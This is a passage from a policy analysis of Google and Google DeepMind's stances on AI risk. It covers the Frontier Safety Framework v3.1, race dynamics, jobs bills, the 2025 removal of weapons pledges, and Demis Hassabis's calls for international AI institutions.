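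Version 3.1 also mentions structural risks by name. Google DeepMind warns that AI able to speed up AI research could make misuse, misalignment and structural risks worse, and could reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks". This goes further than the 2025 safety paper.

The remedies address only part of the danger described in the warning. If a model speeds up AI research, Google DeepMind requires security for its weights, and safeguards before outside release or high-risk internal use. It does not require those deployment safeguards before further development. Google could therefore secure such a model and keep training its successor at full speed, even though the speed of progress is what threatens society's ability to respond.

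Two other provisions could weaken protection across the industry. When Google DeepMind judges whether people might misuse a new model, it may consider what competitors have already released. If a rival's equally capable model has few safeguards, Google's release adds little danger. Google DeepMind may also accept security that matches what other developers apply to similar models. Both provisions make sense for a single decision, but if every developer followed them, the least careful one would set the standard for all. The framework permits this reasoning without requiring it, and Google DeepMind says its security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum.

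A binding rule would solve the problem that Google DeepMind describes, but the company doesn't call for one in the framework's protocols. It recommends security levels to other developers there, and in its 2025 announcement it urged the industry to move faster toward common standards. Google DeepMind also aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the update an improvement overall but criticised its thin section on governance and its reliance on the company's own judgement.

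Hassabis's proposed standards body would fill only part of the gap. Its tests could become compulsory, but in a list of best practices, Hassabis wrote that frontier developers would "be encouraged" to maintain strong internal cybersecurity. His plan would therefore leave this precaution voluntary, although Google DeepMind thinks every developer must take it.

Google's competitors want similar institutions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI basically agreed on independent testing, a single American-led system with international reach, and a responsible body that can restrict models it considers too dangerous. Amodei would model the body on the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency.

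The framework is the closest Google has come to addressing race dynamics in the company's own name. It identifies the collective problem and recommends specific protections for everyone to adopt. Those recommendations are directed at other companies, so the framework does not discuss a law that would enforce them.

### Jobs and the gains from AI

Google has been much more willing to ask for legislation on jobs. In June 2026, it endorsed eight more bipartisan US bills, bringing its total to 14 by PPC Land's count. The bills would collect data on AI's economic effects, teach workers to use AI, and encourage employers to adopt it in ways that help employees instead of replacing them. One of them, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, sponsored by Senators Jim Banks and Maggie Hassan, is meant to give policymakers better evidence about the economy.

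Unlike these endorsements, Google's training programmes aren't policy positions, since they include no request to government. The largest recent example is a plan with the Manufacturing Institute to train 40,000 workers in AI skills and extend apprenticeships to 15 more American regions, according to Axios' *Inside Google's AI jobs push* (2026). Google's economic research, which includes work on entry-level jobs and on AI designed to help workers, doesn't propose legislation either.

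Google's requests follow from its optimistic forecast that AI will "change far more jobs than it replaces". If that is right, training and better data could address much of the disruption. But retraining would achieve much less if AI also learns the new tasks, as the argument about gradual disempowerment assumes.

The data bills are useful under either forecast. Korinek and Lockwood recommended preparing for the loss of wages before wages collapse, and a government can't time those preparations well without knowing where AI is replacing people. Supporting measurement also commits Google to very little, since Congress could collect the data and then do nothing.

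Axios reported that Google wanted to shape Washington's approach to AI and jobs before policymakers did so themselves, and that its ideas might not satisfy unions, which want stronger bargaining power and protections for workers. Bargaining power matters here because it is the influence that workers lose in the disempowerment argument. A course in using AI makes a worker more productive but doesn't replace a union's ability to make an employer negotiate.

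The bills Google has endorsed, as described by Google and PPC Land, would not give citizens a share of AI companies' profits. Hassabis came closer to this issue in his July essay, when he asked what "new economic models" would help everyone thrive once AI had made goods abundant. He offered no answer and said technologists should not decide this alone.

Both of Google's main competitors have been more adventurous. In October 2025, Anthropic published policy options for different levels of disruption, including taxes on AI use and national investment funds with stakes in AI, though it presented them as ideas to study, not demands. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in the growth AI brings. Google's requests are more specific in that it supports actual bills that Congress could pass this year, but those bills would not change who owns AI.

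Google therefore addresses job disruption by asking for legislation. Its published positions on jobs do not cover the loss of human influence that might follow or how to share the gains.

### Weapons and human control

In February 2025, Google revised its AI principles on the same day that Google DeepMind described security as a collective-action problem. In the original 2018 principles, Google had promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In the revision, Google removed those promises and committed to "appropriate human oversight" and to widely accepted principles of international law.

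Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the change. They described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead the development of AI. They also wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together, including on national security.

The principles are company policy. They govern Google's own conduct and don't ask governments to act. Still, Google dropped a restriction while pointing to international competition, much as the theory of race dynamics predicts. That competition caused the change is only an inference, because Google may simply have wanted to sell more to governments. The revision works mildly against efforts to limit a race between states, because it treats leadership as the goal and removes a limit on Google's own conduct. It doesn't oppose any particular agreement.

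The loss of Google's promise about weapons soon mattered in practice. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in 2026 after trying to stop Google from making a deal with the Department of War, the renamed Defense Department. Mowshowitz, who recounts Turner's story, says the deal lets the department use Google's models for essentially anything, including autonomous weapons.

Autonomous weapons would make governments less dependent on soldiers who can refuse orders, so a supplier that accepted no limits on them would strengthen a cause of gradual disempowerment. If Turner's account is accurate, Google's conduct works against efforts to preserve human control. A refusal by Google might not have changed much by itself, since the department can buy from other companies, but that is typical of a structural risk. A contract is also not a policy position, and it doesn't show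 what law Google would support.

Civilian government raises a different question about which decisions officials and judges should keep for themselves. In *Our views on AI Policy*, Google lists "accelerate government innovation" among its aims. Faster adoption of AI could give citizens better services while leaving people in charge, or it could make officials' role a formality. The aim is compatible with both outcomes, so it doesn't count for or against human control, and the promise of "appropriate" oversight doesn't specify which decisions would need it.

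### A CERN for AI

Hassabis has called for international AI institutions for years. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported that he wanted bodies modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, and on CERN, the European physics laboratory funded by its member states. He has since suggested adding a body to watch for unsafe AI projects, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check how countries use nuclear material.

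A scientific panel could help governments agree on the danger but couldn't restrain anyone. If countries reached an agreement, inspectors could reassure each one that its rivals were keeping it. A CERN for AI would change the race itself, because developers who shared the results would have much less reason to fear each other's success. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis described the best scientists collaborating rigorously on the final steps toward AGI, with all of society involved. However, a single joint project would also concentrate a great deal of power.

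Ten days after Google revised its principles, Hassabis told Axios (2025) that rules for AI had "to be international", because "otherwise you'll get nations competing". He had just co-signed a statement that presented such competition as a fact and leadership as a goal for democracies. The two views are compatible if he wants democracies to lead only until countries can agree on rules. But he was already pessimistic that they would, and compared the problem to the world's poor record on climate change.

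Hassabis has consistently been concerned about competition. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him as having a "gnawing feeling" that building AGI safely mattered much more than the commercial race. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), in June he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for regulation quick enough to keep up. The American standards body he proposed in July is more modest than a CERN. It could start without China's consent, and he told Axios he hoped to see it working by the end of the year.

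Alphabet has made it harder to separate Demis Hassabis's views from its own. In August 2026, Hassabis gave up daily management of Google DeepMind. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* reports that Sundar Pichai told employees the new role would let Hassabis concentrate on "actively shaping the future of AGI", and called this work "vitally important to Alphabet and humanity". Alphabet therefore supports his public role, but in these remarks Pichai doesn't endorse a CERN for AI, an inspection agency or any other particular institution.

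Hassabis addresses race dynamics by calling for international bodies that might reduce competition between countries, which he names as the problem. He is speaking for himself, and Google does not appear to have asked a government to create either body. OpenAI went further as a company in May 2023, when its leaders wrote on its official blog that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence.
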